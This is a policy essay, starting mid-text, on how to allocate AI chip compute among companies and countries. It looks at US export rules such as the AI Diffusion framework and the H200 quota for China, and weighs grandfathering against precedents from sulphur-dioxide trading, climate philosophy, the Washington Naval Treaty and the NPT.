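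These limits were percentages of each company's total compute, like the AI Futures Project's 15 percent cap, so its foreign allowance would have grown whenever it bought more chips. The rule that companies keep half their compute in the United States probably wouldn't have forced many to move chips at first, because most new AI compute was going there anyway. It would have mattered more later if cheap power or Gulf money had drawn new data centres abroad. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025), the rule would encourage companies to build more data centres in the United States.

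SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) concluded that the rule had arguably made it easier for Microsoft, Google and Amazon to send chips abroad. Their smaller competitors faced the country caps or a long application process. The rule would therefore have favoured the companies that already owned the most compute, even though it didn't use their past holdings to set any limits.

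### How the Bureau chose the tiers

The Bureau gave two criteria for the top tier. A country's government had to have taken measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The second criterion is close to a test of whether a country is a useful ally. The rule contained no scores or formula, so a government left out could not tell how far short it had fallen or what would move it into the top tier.

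An alliance with the United States did not guarantee a place in the top tier. Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle tier, while Ireland, which is neutral but hosts many American data centres, was in the top tier. Neither criterion included how much compute a country already had, but most countries that were friendly to the United States and had a large AI or chip industry were in the top tier.

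The size of the quotas depended more openly on who was already ahead. The Bureau cited a law that treats American technological leadership as a national security matter, and it set each company quota according to how far behind the frontier it would keep the holder. The Diffusion rule started from what the leader would soon have and gave others a safely smaller amount, whereas a Montreal-style baseline starts from past use. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release that the government had also considered allies' desire to share in the benefits of AI.

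### Reactions

The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen and trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy American chips without limits. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also criticised his country's placement. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would feel slighted, "and bitterly so".

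Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule misguided. Microsoft had more to gain from it than most companies, but its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration in February 2025 to remove the quantity limits on the middle tier. He warned that customers there would turn to China if they couldn't count on a supply of American chips.

Several analysts made the same argument. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation told TechTarget that pressing countries to choose between the United States and China risked alienating partners and strengthening China. Brookings argued against the rule in *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*. Carnegie was more sympathetic to the government's dilemma: selling chips widely earns money and can draw countries away from China, but it also gives up some control over the technology.

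The weak point in the argument about China was that a country turning to China in 2025 would have found few chips to buy. CSIS judged that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term because it was at least one or two generations behind in both performance and manufacturing capacity. CSIS was more worried about the long run, when middle-tier governments would have had time to adapt to the rule and reduce their dependence on the United States.

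Anthropic supported the rule, unlike some other American companies. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential for competing with China and reducing smuggling, and asked the government to keep and strengthen it. The risk of smuggling is a serious argument for country caps. If only China has a limit, smugglers can buy chips through any other country, and a sudden rise in that country's orders breaks no rule.

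### Withdrawal in May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Its main reasons were that the requirements would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and that they would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Bureau told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

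The quotas never took practical effect, so nobody learned whether excluded countries would have turned to China or worked together. The Trump administration instead negotiated with individual governments. In May 2025, news reports described a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Diffusion rule would have capped the country at 50,000 over three years, not counting chips held by validated companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved far fewer, up to 35,000 chips each for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain.

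Bargaining of this kind can account for a country's size and reliability, unlike a uniform cap. But it favours governments with money to invest in the United States, and it leaves poorer countries without a published number to rely on, whereas under a cap of 50,000 Portugal would at least have known how much it could buy.

### Half of what Americans have bought

China had no numerical quota under the Diffusion rule, only a presumption that the Bureau would refuse export licenses. This policy changed after 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, as JD Supra reports. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory.

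The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau now decides case by case whether to license exports of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This covers the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay any order from an American customer or use factory capacity needed for one. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the chips may not go to military users.

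The exporter must also show that its total exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will be no more than 50 percent of the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count runs from the product's first shipment to American customers to the date of the application. If U is the number of H200s that American customers have received so far, China and Macau may receive at most 0.5 × U in total.

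The quota caps exports to China at one H200 for every two that American customers buy. It resembles a rolling baseline, except that it is based on cumulative American purchases, so it can rise but never fall.

Counting from the launch date makes the rule much looser than a limit on current purchases. Suppose American customers bought 900,000 H200s in the first two years and 100,000 in the third, after most of them had switched to newer chips. If China had bought none before then, it could buy 500,000 in the third year, five times the American purchases that year. A limit of half of current purchases would allow only 50,000.

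### Effect on the ratio

A limit of one chip for every two does not produce a 2 to 1 ratio between the countries, because it applies to each product separately. American companies also own newer Nvidia chips that China can't buy and chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves. If the United States has A chips in all and China has C, the ratio after China buys its full allowance is

A / (C + 0.5 × U).

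The next table shows the result for different values of U, using the earlier estimates of 12.8 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 1.16 million held by Chinese companies. The American total stays at 12.8 million because it already includes the H200s. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent.

| H200s shipped in the US | China's allowance | Chinese total afterwards | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
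| None | 0 | 1.16 million | 11 to 1 |
| 500,000 | 250,000 | 1.41 million | 9.1 to 1 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 1.66 million | 7.7 to 1 |
| 2 million | 1 million | 2.16 million | 5.9 to 1 |

If Americans had bought a million H200s, the rule would let China increase its compute by 43 percent, which would reduce the American lead by almost a third. If every American chip had been eligible, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall to 1.7 to 1. The United States can restore the old ratio by buying newer chips quickly enough, but the rule doesn't require it to. The 50 percent test also doesn't count Chinese-made or smuggled chips.

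The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the conditions as a way to keep China's capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply, a much weaker aim than preserving the present lead. In a press release (BIS, 2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### Limits on the ratio itself

Some critics wanted to manage the total ratio directly. In 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, proposed a "rolling technical threshold". The United States would sell China only chips slightly better than those China could make in quantity, and would aim to hold China's total AI compute to a tenth of the American total. In a given year the permitted sales would be

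0.1 × A − C − H,

where A and C are the two countries' totals and H is the number of chips that China is expected to make for itself that year.

With 12.8 million American chips, the Chinese ceiling would be 1.28 million, which leaves room for 120,000 more before subtracting Chinese production. If officials added Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips, China would already be 540,000 over the ceiling and could buy nothing. AI Frontiers warns about errors in estimating China's compute, and here the uncertainty is several times larger than the quota. Nvidia would lose one permitted sale for each additional chip Huawei was expected to make, so it would have a reason to argue for low estimates of Huawei's output.

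Moolenaar's formula would hold China at a tenth as long as China could not make more chips than its ceiling allowed. The United States can attempt this with export controls because they don't require China's consent. China would have little reason to sign a treaty that took away its chance to catch up.

Members of Congress also proposed rules that did not use a ratio. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to embargoed countries. The January rule has a milder version of this requirement, a certification that no American order will be delayed. Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act in December 2025. For 30 months, it would bar sales to China of any chip better than those already permitted. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block large chip sales, as it can with weapons sales.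 The GAIN AI Act and the SAFE Chips Act would have restricted the H200 much more than a limit of half did, at least while American demand exceeded supply.

### How many chips China bought

Actual sales in the first half of 2026 were very small. Kessler told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that these exports included those to Hong Kong, and that the United States had already approved more sales than had taken place.

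American reluctance does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Kessler pressing staff to approve sales faster. China was less eager to buy. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had complained that China was "rejecting" the chip even as the United States published its rule.

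China allowed the first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent in August, under its own case-by-case import licences. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reports that the United States was understood to have licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China. By August, Chinese chips had taken much of the market that Nvidia had hoped to regain.

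If both companies bought their full allowance, Chinese firms would own 1.36 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.16 million, and the ratio would fall from 11:1 to 9.4:1. The change would be smaller if chips were counted by location, since most of the added chips would be in other countries. Each company's allowance would still be twice the basic cap the Diffusion rule had set for Poland or India.

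China chose to buy far less than its quota allowed. Its government wants companies to use domestic chips, so it gave up compute in the short term to build an industry that American officials can't cut off. A treaty that set its baseline from 2026 purchases would penalise China for that choice.

The United States has since turned its attention back to chips that Chinese and other users can access abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to tighten control over sales to data centres run by third parties. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the new interim rule restricts such sales in countries under an arms embargo and adds a licence requirement for five more countries. H200 sales going into December 2026 depended on case-by-case licences from both the United States and China. The 50 percent limit was not what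 held those sales down, judging by the figures from July and August.

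## The case for grandfathering

The most common argument for grandfathering starts from the fact that a treaty needs the consent of the countries it limits. The United States, by contrast, could set its chip quotas in 2025 without India's or Poland's consent.

### Getting the largest holders to join

A compute limit achieves little unless the countries with most of the chips accept it, and they will accept it only if it doesn't leave them much worse off. Quotas in proportion to past holdings cut every party's holdings by the same percentage, which preserves their relative positions. If these claims are all true, a workable agreement needs a historical baseline or something close to it.

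The first statement is hard to dispute for AI, since an agreement without the United States would leave out about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. The second depends on what the United States expects to happen without an agreement. It might give up part of its lead, as it would under MIRI's draft, if it expected an unrestrained race to end in disaster. If it expected to win the race safely, it might refuse even a limit that kept the present ratio.

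Congress tried something similar in 1990, when it decided to limit sulphur dioxide, the gas from coal-fired power plants that causes acid rain. *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) describes the programme, which gave power plants free allowances, each good for one ton of emissions. Plants had to buy more if their emissions exceeded their allowances, and could sell or save any they didn't use. The programme began in 1995 with the 263 most polluting generating units. From 2000 it capped about 3,200 units at 8.95 million tons a year, roughly half of what power plants had emitted in 1980.

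Congress set each unit's free allowances by multiplying the average amount of fuel it burned per year from 1985 to 1987 by a standard emission rate. In the second phase that rate was generally 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million BTU, a measure of the heat in the fuel. Suppose two plants each burned 40 trillion BTU a year, but one emitted 80,000 tons and the other, with cleaner coal, 30,000. Each would get 24,000 allowances, so the dirtier plant would have to cut its emissions by 70 percent or buy more allowances. If Congress had grandfathered emissions instead, the dirtier plant would have received about 34,900 of the same 48,000 allowances and the cleaner one 13,100. The formula Congress chose gave plants more allowances for having burned more fuel, but not for having emitted more per BTU.

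Ohio's power companies relied on high-sulphur coal and faced especially high costs, so Congress gave them bonus allowances. According to *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (Hahn and Stavins, 2010), this won the key support of Ohio's senator John Glenn. Free allowances helped to pass the law, but in Ohio's case Congress had to give more than the historical formula provided.

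A treaty is a harder test of the participation argument than a domestic law. Congress needed senators' votes, but no power company could opt out once the law had passed. Any country, including a latecomer, can refuse to join a treaty. The 1986 baseline suited the largest users of CFCs, but India and China joined the Montreal Protocol only after concessions in 1990. If a compute limit needs both the United States and China to take part, the participation argument supports whatever division both will accept, which may not be the present ratio.

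It also does not show that the division would be fair. The philosopher Luc Bovens's *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011) compares such bargains to concessions to the Mafia, which may prevent a bloodbath but are not considered fair by anybody. Carl Knight's *What is grandfathering?* (2012) similarly compares them to protection money. A defender can accept both comparisons and reply that countries may still have a duty to make any agreement that will reduce a serious harm. This justifies signing an unequal treaty when nothing better is available, but the weaker parties would have good reason to reopen it as soon as they could.

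### When parties can trade their quotas

Under certain conditions, trading leads to the same final use of permits, at the same lowest total cost, however the government first hands them out. Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property. When it holds, legislators can use free permits to win support without making the programme less effective or more expensive.

Suppose an agreement allows companies A and B to run 100 chips between them, and they may trade the rights. Each company puts its first chips to the best use, so extra chips are worth less and less. A's chip number x earns 120 − x dollars a day, and B's chip number y earns 80 − y. The companies will trade until one more chip is worth the same to both:

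120 − x = 80 − y, with x + y = 100.

A therefore runs 70 chips, B runs 30, and a right costs $50 a day. If grandfathering gives A 90 rights and B 10, A sells 20 to B. If each starts with 50, B sells 20 to A. A and B run the same number of chips either way, but grandfathering gives A 40 more rights than the equal split, worth $2,000 a day. So the first allocation affects how wealth is divided even when the independence property holds.

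One of the conditions is that nobody can control the price. A company with many permits to sell can raise the price by holding some back. If it also competes with the buyers, it has another reason to do so, because expensive permits raise its rivals' costs. In the example, if A refused to sell, B would be limited to 10 chips. A would earn about $800 a day from the 20 permits it kept, whereas B could have earned $1,200 from them. Hahn and Stavins find that this distortion is worse when a dominant seller starts with a disproportionately large share of the permits. Grandfathering gives the largest shares to the companies that are already dominant.

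The independence property has held fairly well in real programmes. VoxEU's *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians* reports strong support for it in four of eight trading systems and moderate support in two more. Support was weak in the early years of the sulphur dioxide programme and strong later. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that costs were 51 percent above the possible minimum in 1995 and 59 percent in 1996, partly because plant operators lacked information and experience. Even so, studies put the savings over conventional regulation at 15 to 90 percent. Support was only moderate for trade in CFC rights under the Montreal Protocol, probably because of market power. Compute probably resembles CFCs more than sulphur dioxide, because a few large firms dominate it.

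The United States restricts chip sales to China for strategic reasons, so it is unlikely to sell China the right to run more chips. Without trade, the first allocation between the two countries would also be the final one. The independence property is a better argument for grandfathering among companies in one country, where the government can make the rights tradable and break up a monopoly.

### Investments made under the old rules

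Companies bought their chips legally and often planned years ahead. If a government then orders them to switch off half, they lose money for doing something it had allowed. According to the reliance argument, a new rule should not suddenly destroy such investments, and a quota based on past holdings protects at least part of their value.

*The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics* (Kamminga, 2020) summarises the philosopher Rudolf Schuessler's defence of a version of grandfathering for emissions. By the time the world became aware of global warming, around 1990, industrial economies already depended on fossil fuels. Schuessler treats this as bad luck and argues that people deserve time to adapt to such a shock. The extra emission rights they receive should therefore shrink as they adapt.

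Investors have a weaker claim if they could see the limit coming. The philosopher Axel Gosseries rejects reliance claims for emissions after 1995, except during a transition, because by then high emitters should have known that their emissions were too high. Gosseries compares these emitters to men who lose unfair privileges when their employer stops discriminating against women, and who can't demand compensation from the women. Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, replies that some men lose more than others, so the less affected men could compensate the more affected ones. Knight also doubts that ordinary people in a high-emitting country are to blame for its policies, or that the harm was as obvious to them as the harm of slavery was to a slave owner.

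A company that built a data centre in 2026 can't easily claim that a limit on compute took it by surprise. MIRI had published its draft agreement the year before, and in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown. Those three companies would have an especially weak claim for chips they ordered afterwards. Other investors have a better case, because President Trump rejected the calls and no government had announced a date or level for a limit. They could foresee that a limit was possible, but not what it would require. A hospital that had come to depend on an AI service would have a better case still, because it had no reason to follow the debate.

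Reliance claims on chips also expire quickly. If a chip lasts five years, its owner can't rely on it after that. The reliance argument could justify a quota that starts near past holdings and moves to another rule over a few years, or a cash payment for each chip the owner has to switch off. It doesn't entitle the companies that were largest in 2026 to the same share of chips made in 2040.

Temporary protection is hard to end, though. Since 1970 the US Clean Air Act has required new power plants to install expensive pollution controls, without requiring comparable spending at existing ones. This made it profitable to keep old plants running, and some that seemed near the end of their lives in 1970 were still in use 45 years later. Their owners also had a strong reason to spend money defending the exemption and trying to extend it. Holders of a compute quota would have the same reason to fight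 its expiry.

### Claims from first use

Bovens argues that past use can create a moral claim, and starts from John Locke's seventeenth-century account of property. On this account, people may fence off unowned land and farm it, as long as they leave "enough and as good" for others and take no more than they can use. Fencing must stop when more of it would leave others worse off, but the existing farmers keep their land even though their plots are unequal.

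The atmosphere was also unowned when industry began emitting greenhouse gases into it, and at first it had plenty of room for them. Nobody can fence off part of its capacity to absorb them, so a claim to that capacity has to take the form of a quota. Bovens compares the situation to a lake where the fishers discover too late that there are too many boats. They would have to cut back, perhaps with larger cuts for the richest, but few people would conclude that everyone living near the lake should get an equal share of the catch.

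Bovens argues that only use from before the limit was reached can support the claim, and that users must still leave enough for others afterwards. The second condition draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a desert where every well but one dries up. If the owner of the last well was merely lucky, he may not charge whatever he likes for water. A lake with a fixed number of boat licences is different, because people without a licence can find another hobby, whereas a country without emission rights can't industrialise. If Americans had emitted 100 times as much per person as Indians when the limit was reached, Bovens thinks it would border on "moral madness" to fix their rights at that ratio permanently. He proposes unequal quotas that steadily converge, while rich countries help pay for poorer ones to adapt and cut emissions.

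With compute, it isn't obvious what the unowned resource would be, since companies buy their chips from other companies. The closest equivalent is the total amount of AI compute that the world can safely run. Once a treaty caps that amount, every chip that one party runs leaves one fewer for the others, so no new use can leave enough and as good. A claim would have to date from before the world's total reached the level of the cap. If the cap is a fraction c of today's stock and the stock has been growing g-fold a year, that happened

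ln(1/c) / ln(g)

years ago. At the average growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a cap at half of today's stock points to a baseline seven months ago, and a cap at a tenth to one almost two years ago. The stricter the limit, the earlier the baseline this argument supports. That would probably help China, whose share has been falling.

Even the earlier use may not meet Locke's condition of leaving "enough and as good" for others. Locke's farmers were all free to fence off land, but the United States has restricted China's access to the best AI chips since 2022. Chinese companies could not freely buy more compute, so American companies' use did not meet the condition. An American company might answer that the government made this rule, but the American government can't give that answer when it claims a national quota.

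Knight objects to the Lockean approach as a whole because people born later find nothing left to claim, even if everyone has the same right to claim unowned things. Kamminga tries to avoid this problem by basing the claim on creation instead of first use. On this view, coal became a resource only because some societies worked out how to use it, so those societies have a special claim to go on using it. The argument suits chips better than coal, because people make chips. However, it would favour the engineers and manufacturers, including those in Taiwan, more than a cloud company that bought the most chips in the baseline year.

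### Past use as one reason among several

Kamminga quotes Simon Caney, the best-known critic of grandfathering among climate philosophers, who objected in 2009 that it would keep developing countries poor and reward those who had caused the problem. The second objection applies directly to AI, since the companies with the most compute built the systems that led people to propose a limit. In *Just Emissions* (2012), Caney also rejects equal shares for everyone, because people's needs differ. Some live in colder places, for example, and some depend on medical equipment that uses electricity.

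Knight thinks these criticisms defeat only the strong form of grandfathering, which he defines as the view that past emissions increase a party's entitlement to future ones. In the strong form, nothing else counts, while in the weak form, past emissions only break ties. Knight defends a moderate form, in which past emissions always count for something but other reasons, such as poverty, can outweigh them.

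Knight argues that people who have built their lives around high emissions suffer more when they have to come down to a given level. Suppose that two equally rich countries, High and Low, emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must reduce their total to 10. The last row of the table shows the division he suggests.

| Rule | High may emit | Low may emit | Cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 | 5 and 0 |
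| Strict proportion to past emissions | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 and 1.7 |
| Moderate grandfathering | 6 | 4 | 4 and 1 |

High gets more than Low but less than its old share. A poor country would have a stronger claim than either. Knight suggests that it might get 6 of 10 tonnes if it shared them with High, and 7 if it shared them with Low. High's past emissions therefore still count, but they add only one tonne to its share. As a real example, Knight compares Australia with Germany, which is about as rich but emits half as much per person. Limiting both to 6 tons per person would cut Australians' emissions by 67 percent and Germans' by 33 percent. Limits of 8 tons for Australians and 5 for Germans would bring the cuts closer together, at 56 and 44 percent.

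How long grandfathering should last depends on how long people continue to rely on their old level of emissions. Knight allows that it could be permanent in principle, but his case is strongest for a transition, while people replace their current cars and power stations.

For compute, the same reasoning protects chips that run finished models more than chips used to develop new ones, because customers already depend on the finished models and not yet on the others. A moderate rule might therefore grandfather only the first use. It would also give the United States a stronger claim against Japan, which is rich but has little AI compute, than against a poorer country. Many customers of American data centres live abroad, so protecting them doesn't require Americans to keep the chips.

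Knight replies to the objection that grandfathering rewards polluters by pointing out that the extra rights only spare high emitters a larger loss. This is less convincing for companies, because a limit can make them richer. Owners of compute quotas, like the American CFC producers who received free rights, could end up richer than before the limit unless the government taxed the windfall or sold the rights.

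### An answer both sides can calculate

Negotiators who will never agree on what is fair still have to choose a way to divide compute. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people in this position often settle on an option that stands out, which he called a focal point, because each expects the others to choose it too. Past use could be a focal point for compute because it describes the status quo and negotiators can adopt it without agreeing on a theory of justice.

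Equal shares per person stand out just as clearly, at least to countries that would gain from them. Before the Copenhagen climate talks in 2009, Denmark and other developed countries drafted a text that would have halved world emissions by 2050 and cut those of developed countries by 80 percent. When the draft leaked, developing countries calculated that it would still let people in rich countries emit about twice as much as everyone else. Bovens recounts the outcry that followed. Developing countries judged the draft by the shares that would remain, even though developed countries had offered the larger percentage cut.

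Measures of past use also depend on which year is chosen and what is counted. Knight notes that negotiators choose single base years mainly because governments publish annual statistics. A cold country that had an unusually warm base year would get too small a quota. For compute, negotiators would first have to agree on what to count and whose estimates to use.

A focal point can still help if it rules out most of the alternatives. The Washington Naval Conference kept its ratio of 5 to 3 through the bargaining over individual battleships. Negotiators on compute might likewise agree to start from recorded holdings and then bargain over the adjustments. Agreeing on a counting method would be easier before anyone knew the results, but both governments can already estimate what each method would give them.

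### Fewer developers to watch

Grandfathering could also keep the number of leading AI developers small, an argument that has no close parallel in climate policy. If any leading developer could produce a dangerous model, each additional one is another that inspectors have to watch and that might make a serious mistake. Five companies already own 71 percent of the world's AI compute. A historical baseline would leave most of it with them, while a rule that spread it evenly could give dozens of new developers enough chips to train a powerful model.

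Inspection is easier when chips are concentrated in large data centres, whatever country they are in and whoever owns them. The world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would fill 171 data centres of 100,000 each, which inspectors could visit regularly, or 17,100 data centres of 1,000 each, which they could not. Concentrating chips in a few very large developers, however, leaves more room for cheating within each company, since even a small auditing error could hide enough chips for a large secret project.

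Concentration also gives the remaining companies more power to raise prices and to keep rivals small by holding on to spare quotas. A government that relied on two or three of them for its own AI services would hesitate to shut down their data centres, even after a serious violation. Concentration might therefore make breaches easier to detect but harder to punish. A treaty could avoid some of this by keeping the chips in a few sites and giving more companies and countries the right to use them. Inspectors would still have only a few buildings to watch, and the parties would not need to base anyone's share on past holdings.

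## The objection that a frozen ratio fixes who is stronger

A quota based on past holdings would let the United States keep its lead in compute, which makes a limit easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing. The objection has four steps:

1. Compute gives a country economic and military power relative to its rivals.
2. A historical baseline fixes how much compute each country has relative to the others.
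3. A country that starts behind and signs therefore accepts a lower rank for as long as the agreement lasts.
4. No major power accepts this if it expects to catch up without an agreement.

The economic half of step 1 is better documented than the other half. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. The rest lets them sell AI services widely, try more research ideas and reinvest efficiency gains. China can do less of this, and its smaller capacity to supply AI services or export chips limits its influence abroad.

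CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* disputes that national totals matter. It argues that China needs only enough chips for one laboratory to match the Americans, just as nuclear deterrence doesn't require parity. CSIS thought China had enough for the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and possibly for runs several times larger. But it also expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030. If so, a quota frozen at the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies held at the end of 2025 would be too small for even one such model, and the national total would matter.

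Step 2 is true of compute but not of AI as a whole. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months, despite the large American lead in chips. A country with fewer chips can still build models that are nearly as good, though it would have more trouble running as many copies of them.

### Why refrigerants were easier

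When a country considered limits on CFCs, its interest had roughly two parts:

benefit to country i = v(qᵢ) − d(Q).

Here v(qᵢ) is the value of the chemicals the country may use, and d(Q) is the harm it suffers from the world total Q. If India made more refrigerators, Americans lost a little ozone, but India did not become a threat to them. Compute adds a third part:

benefit to country i = v(qᵢ) − d(Q) + w(qᵢ / qⱼ),

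where w is the value of being strong relative to a rival j. An equal percentage cut reduces the danger d and leaves the ratio where it was. A country that expected the ratio to stay the same anyway loses nothing from the third part, but a country that expected to improve its position gives that up.

The third part also makes it harder to win a reluctant country's consent with concessions. Rich countries could give India and China a larger CFC allowance, and pay to convert their factories, without becoming weaker. If the United States gave China a larger compute quota, it would lose as much relative strength as China gained. Friedman makes this criticism of the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The agreement would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Friedman thinks are the terms Washington is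 least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. Even if both governments fear uncontrolled AI, they may find no division of compute that suits them both.

### How the battleship ratio came about

The great powers faced the same problem with battleships after the First World War. In 1921 Japan spent about a third of its government budget on its navy, and the United States was building 16 large warships. The American navy's planners first proposed limits based on what each country needed, but their estimate of American needs would have made the American fleet bigger. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, and Admiral William Pratt instead worked out a plan based on the ships each country already had.

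Partly built ships counted in proportion to the work done, so a half-finished 40,000-ton battleship counted as 20,000 tons. In a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes wrote that on this basis the ratio of the American fleet to the Japanese was closer to 10 to 5 than to 10 to 6. The United States had proposed 10 to 6 "to be very liberal". Hughes warned that if countries could claim more based on national needs, they would return to competitive building. The ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan was therefore a historical baseline, rounded in Japan's favour.

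The treaty applied the same ratio to aircraft carriers, allowing 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). France and Italy were each allowed 175,000 tons of battleships, a third of the American limit. The treaty restricted the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, so the powers could keep competing to build more of them.

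Japan wanted 70 percent of American strength instead of 60. According to Naval Gazing (2018), its planners had calculated that they needed 70 percent to win in the western Pacific. They assumed that a fleet attacking across an ocean needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at 70 percent, slightly too weak to attack, but 1.67 times as strong at 60 percent. Under the final limits, the difference came to 52,500 tons for Japan, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed, which by its planners' rule was enough to decide whether Japan could defend itself.

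American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent if it had to. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts that the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the American ratio but asked for something in return. Under Article XIX, the three countries agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The restriction covered the Philippines and Guam, but not Hawaii. Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong but could still build at Singapore, which lay outside the area. Japan accepted the same restriction on Formosa and several smaller island groups.

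An American fleet sailing to fight Japan would therefore have had no strong base west of Hawaii for repairs. This gave Japan some of the safety it had sought from a higher ratio. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) argued that Japan had gained far more than it lost, and called the dispute over 60 or 70 percent "a cloud of dust".

Katō also saw that a limit would reduce the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, similarly argued that the ratio worked well for Japan because Japan could not win a building race with the United States. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes him as saying "it is a treaty to restrict the other parties".

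### Japan gives notice

Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the lower ratio. The dispute returned in 1930, when the powers met in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan won equality in submarines and about 70 percent of American tonnage in the smaller surface ships, but a smaller share in heavy cruisers. Its naval staff accused the government of giving away the country's security. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of the wound the following year.

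By 1934 the treaty's opponents controlled Japan's naval policy. Japan sent Yamamoto to London to propose replacing the ratio, which was based on the fleets of 1921, with a "common upper limit", the same maximum tonnage for every major navy. The United States and Britain refused, arguing that they had more than one ocean to defend. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

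Resentment of the ratio was only one cause. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations, so its government was already breaking with the powers that had written the treaty. But the navy demanded equality, and an adjustment of a few percentage points would not have satisfied it.

Leaving the treaty did not make Japan stronger relative to the United States. In 1940 Congress approved a 70 percent increase in the American fleet, and Japan could not keep up. Yamamoto had been right that the ratio restrained the Americans more. Step 4 therefore depends on what leaders expect to happen without an agreement, and those expectations may be quite wrong. Japan accepted a lower rank when it feared losing a race, then rejected it 12 years later, although American industry was still far larger.

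### The 1967 date for nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, uses a baseline date to decide each country's legal status. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify. Every other country that joins must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let inspectors check its nuclear materials.

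India objected that the treaty put firm obligations on countries without the bomb and almost none on those that had it. India was also concerned about China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff. The treaty would have made China's nuclear advantage over India permanent. India asked for security guarantees, but the nuclear powers offered only a vague promise to act through the UN Security Council. India stayed out, exploded a device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. The cutoff still prevents it from joining as a nuclear-weapon state, and the parties can't change the date without the consent of all five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

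Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without the bomb received two main promises. The treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits the parties to sharing it. It also commits all parties to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. Non-nuclear states have complained ever since that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons.

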